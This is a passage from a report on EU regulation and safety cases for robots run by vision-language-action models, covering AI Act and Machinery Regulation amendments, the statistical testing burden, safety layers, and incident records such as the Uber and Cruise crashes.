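It isn't obvious whether "self-evolving" includes a model that stopped learning before the robot left the factory, as most VLAs do. Intertek (2025), a certification company, takes the term to include behaviour that a system learned during training. A narrower reading would include only systems that keep learning in use. Intertek's reading isn't official, but a manufacturer who relies on the narrower one takes a risk.

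The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, clarify when an AI system has a safety function. Under recital 7 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a system has one if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A system that only automates a task doesn't, even inside a regulated product. A model that only folds towels would therefore not count as a safety component, but one that the manufacturer relies on to avoid people would.

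If a manufacturer's safety case credits the model with keeping people safe, the manufacturer can't reasonably tell the regulator that the model only automates a task. The same applies to a learned person detector inside the safety layer, so a separate safety layer avoids the problem only if it detects people without a learned model.

The amendments also move the detailed AI requirements for machines from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must add them in time for them to apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers can use harmonised standards written for the AI Act, but EUROGIP notes that the Regulation's general safety requirements still apply in full.

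Updates can also have legal consequences. Under the Regulation, a change, including a software change, is a substantial modification if the manufacturer didn't plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and the machine then needs new guards or other protective measures. If a customer retrains the example arm to handle knives and then has to put a fence around it, the retraining could well meet this definition.

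### Two ways to build the case

Two different safety cases could support the claim that a person who reaches into the example arm's workspace will not be harmed. The first relies on the model's reactions. The second relies on a safety layer and assumes that the model may send any command within the arm's limits at any time.

| Element of the case | Relies on the model's reactions | Relies on a safety layer |
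|---|---|---|
| Main argument | The model notices the person and moves away or stops in time | The layer stops the arm in time, whatever the model commands |
| Assumption about the model | It responds correctly to every person | It can't bypass the layer |
| Timing evidence | Longest delay of cameras, network, graphics card and chunk | Longest delay of the sensor, safety processor and brakes |
| Reliability evidence | Very long tests without a dangerous failure | Component failure rates, a proof of the stopping logic and tests of its assumptions |
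| Changes that reopen the case | New model weights, cameras, network or execution software | A new gripper, load, sensor or layout |

### The testing burden for the model

Suppose the target for the model's reactions is at most one dangerous failure per million hours, the upper end of level d. Nobody can calculate this from component data, so the evidence has to come from operation. If failures occur at random at a rate $\lambda$, the chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To support the target with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5% when $\lambda$ is one per million hours:

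$$T = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3.0}{10^{-6}\text{ per hour}} = 3 \text{ million hours}$$

One robot running continuously would need 342 years, and a hundred would need almost three and a half. A single dangerous failure would raise the requirement to 4.7 million hours. The real-robot test of real-time chunking by Black and colleagues lasted 28 hours, which is large by the standards of this research.

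The count would start again after every retraining, unless someone could show that the new model is at least as safe as the old one. Physical Intelligence went from π0 to π0.6 in little more than a year, so even a hundred robots would not finish testing one version before the next was released.

Staged tests can reduce the burden. If people reach into the workspace once an hour, and the only dangerous failure is a missed response, the target becomes one missed response per million reaches. A machine that pushes a dummy hand at the arm every ten seconds completes 3 million reaches in 347 days, and ten machines finish in five weeks. Staged testing is the most promising way to support a case of this kind, but 3 million reaches with the same dummy, lighting and table are weak evidence of how the arm will respond to a child's hand at dusk, and nobody knows in advance which differences will affect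 the model.

Current evidence on whether such models can judge contact is discouraging. In *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration*, Wang, Xu and Huang (2026) generated 2,940 simulated episodes in which a robot and a person share a home. They showed three vision-language models sequences of three moments. One task was to decide whether the robot was moving safely, touching the surroundings or touching a person. The other was to decide whether a collision was about to happen.

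The best Macro-F1 score on either task was 56%. Macro-F1 weights the three answers equally and penalises both missed events and false alarms. When the robot was already touching a person, the models answered correctly 39% of the time on average. A human expert raised false alarms in 22% of near misses. With all camera views available, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in more than three times as many.

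These models answered questions rather than controlling the robot, and a VLA could in principle avoid a hand without being able to describe it. Newer models may score higher, but the human expert reached only 74% on the same clips, partly because the onboard cameras didn't show the robot's whole body and a light touch often left no visible trace. A better model with the same cameras would face the same limit, which is a good reason to measure distance or contact directly.

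### What remains when a safety layer protects people

The case built on a safety layer avoids most of this testing, but the layer itself can fail. Level d permits up to one dangerous failure of a safety function per million hours. A thousand robots running continuously accumulate 8.8 million hours a year, so the layer could fail dangerously up to about nine times a year across the fleet. Such a failure injures someone only if the model also sends a harmful command to an arm near a person before anybody notices the fault. A model that rarely sends harmful commands therefore still adds to safety, and here ordinary test results are useful evidence.

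The layer also protects only against hazards its designers included. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical robot that moves a desk lamp whose cord has caught on a glass pitcher. The arm never comes near the pitcher, but the cord pulls it off the table. A check of the distance between the arm and nearby objects would find nothing wrong.

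**Dropped and spilled loads.** The Machinery Regulation requires precautions against falling objects, and a protective stop can cause them. Tsai and colleagues report that a Franka arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, tilted the water by 22 degrees and spilled it. A stop that took the liquid into account lasted 0.87 seconds and reduced the tilt to 5 degrees. Under the separation formula, the person's travel during the extra 0.14 seconds alone adds 22 cm to the required distance. The layer therefore needs data on what the arm is carrying to set a safe distance, though putting a lid on the container might be simpler.

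**Sharp and hot objects.** The Regulation prohibits sharp edges on accessible parts only as far as a machine's purpose allows, and ISO 10218-2 doesn't cover loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as molten metal. A safety case can exclude knives and boiling water from the stated use, but a VLA may still pick up a knife that someone has left on the table. The case therefore needs a physical measure, such as keeping knives out of the arm's reach, as well as the exclusion in the manual.

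**Falling humanoids.** Under the Regulation, a machine that has stopped must not drift from its stopping position in a way that creates a risk. The Unitree G1 sinks to the floor when it stops. A humanoid 1.3 m tall can land on anyone within roughly that distance. If the designers added its height to the 1.09 m from the example, people would have to stay about 2.4 m away. Alternatively, the designers could show that the balance controller keeps working through every stop, but the controller would then be part of the safety function and have to meet the corresponding reliability requirements.

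A drone can't simply stop, so its safety case has to cover a controlled landing. Neither ISO 10218-2 nor the draft of ISO 25785-1 covers airborne robots, so the case has to draw on aviation rules.

### What incident records can and can't show

The most detailed public investigations of machines that use learned components concern cars. In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and discarded her earlier movements each time, so it couldn't predict where she was going.

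The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then did not brake for one second, a delay that Uber's developers had added because they were worried about false alarms. The car travelled about 17 m in that time. The effect resembles open-loop execution, since the car continued although newer observations showed that it should act differently, but the delay came from a deliberate rule rather than an unfinished chunk.

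In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. Cruise said in its recall filing a month later that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. The car stopped, then pulled over, dragging the woman about 6 m. It should have stayed where it stopped, because pulling over, which was meant to reduce risk, made her injuries worse.

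At least one public allegation involves a humanoid robot. CNBC reported in November 2025 that a former head of product safety at Figure had sued the company. He alleged that one of its robots had malfunctioned and cut a quarter-inch gash into a steel refrigerator door. Figure denied his claims and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. The report included no control logs to show what the robot was doing.

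None of these three incidents can be traced to open-loop execution of an action chunk. This is weak evidence that the practice is safe, because an ordinary accident report would probably not show that a robot was running open-loop. A report that an arm crushed a worker's finger doesn't include the age of the last camera image, and often omits whether a learned model was in control.

European accident data have more basic problems. Under the Machinery Regulation, member states must give the Commission data on accidents and serious near misses every five years for certain categories of machine. The sources include workplace accident statistics and the EU's product alert system. According to draft minutes of an April 2026 meeting at the European Commission (2026), a study of these data encountered inconsistent national figures, limited detail and different reporting methods.

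To find out whether open-loop execution contributed to an accident, investigators would need a log from the robot with at least:

- the time of the camera image behind each command, and the position of that command in its chunk
- the execution horizon, the inference delay and the versions of the model and the execution software
- the images from the seconds before the contact, including those the model never processed
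- the times at which the safety layer detected the person and started to brake
- the measured joint positions and contact forces

Investigators could then run the model again on the first image that shows the person. If the new chunk stops the arm or turns it away, and the arm would have had time to carry it out, faster replanning might have prevented the injury. If the new chunk keeps the arm moving towards the person, faster replanning wouldn't have helped. Because these models start from random noise, investigators would have to repeat the test many times and report how often the arm would stop or turn away.

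Regulators would also need to know the total operating hours, how often people came close to the machine, and how many near misses there were. Without the hours, for example, they couldn't tell whether ten injuries happened over a thousand hours or over ten million, which would be a far lower rate.

Some of this reporting may become compulsory in the EU. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an annotated text of the amendments, shows that the new machinery requirements must reflect Articles 72 and 73 of the AI Act, which cover monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. But those articles apply to high-risk AI systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends largely on whether it performs a safety function. If a manufacturer relies on a separate safety layer and declares that the model only performs a task such as folding towels, these duties may not cover the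 model, even if a command it sends injures someone.
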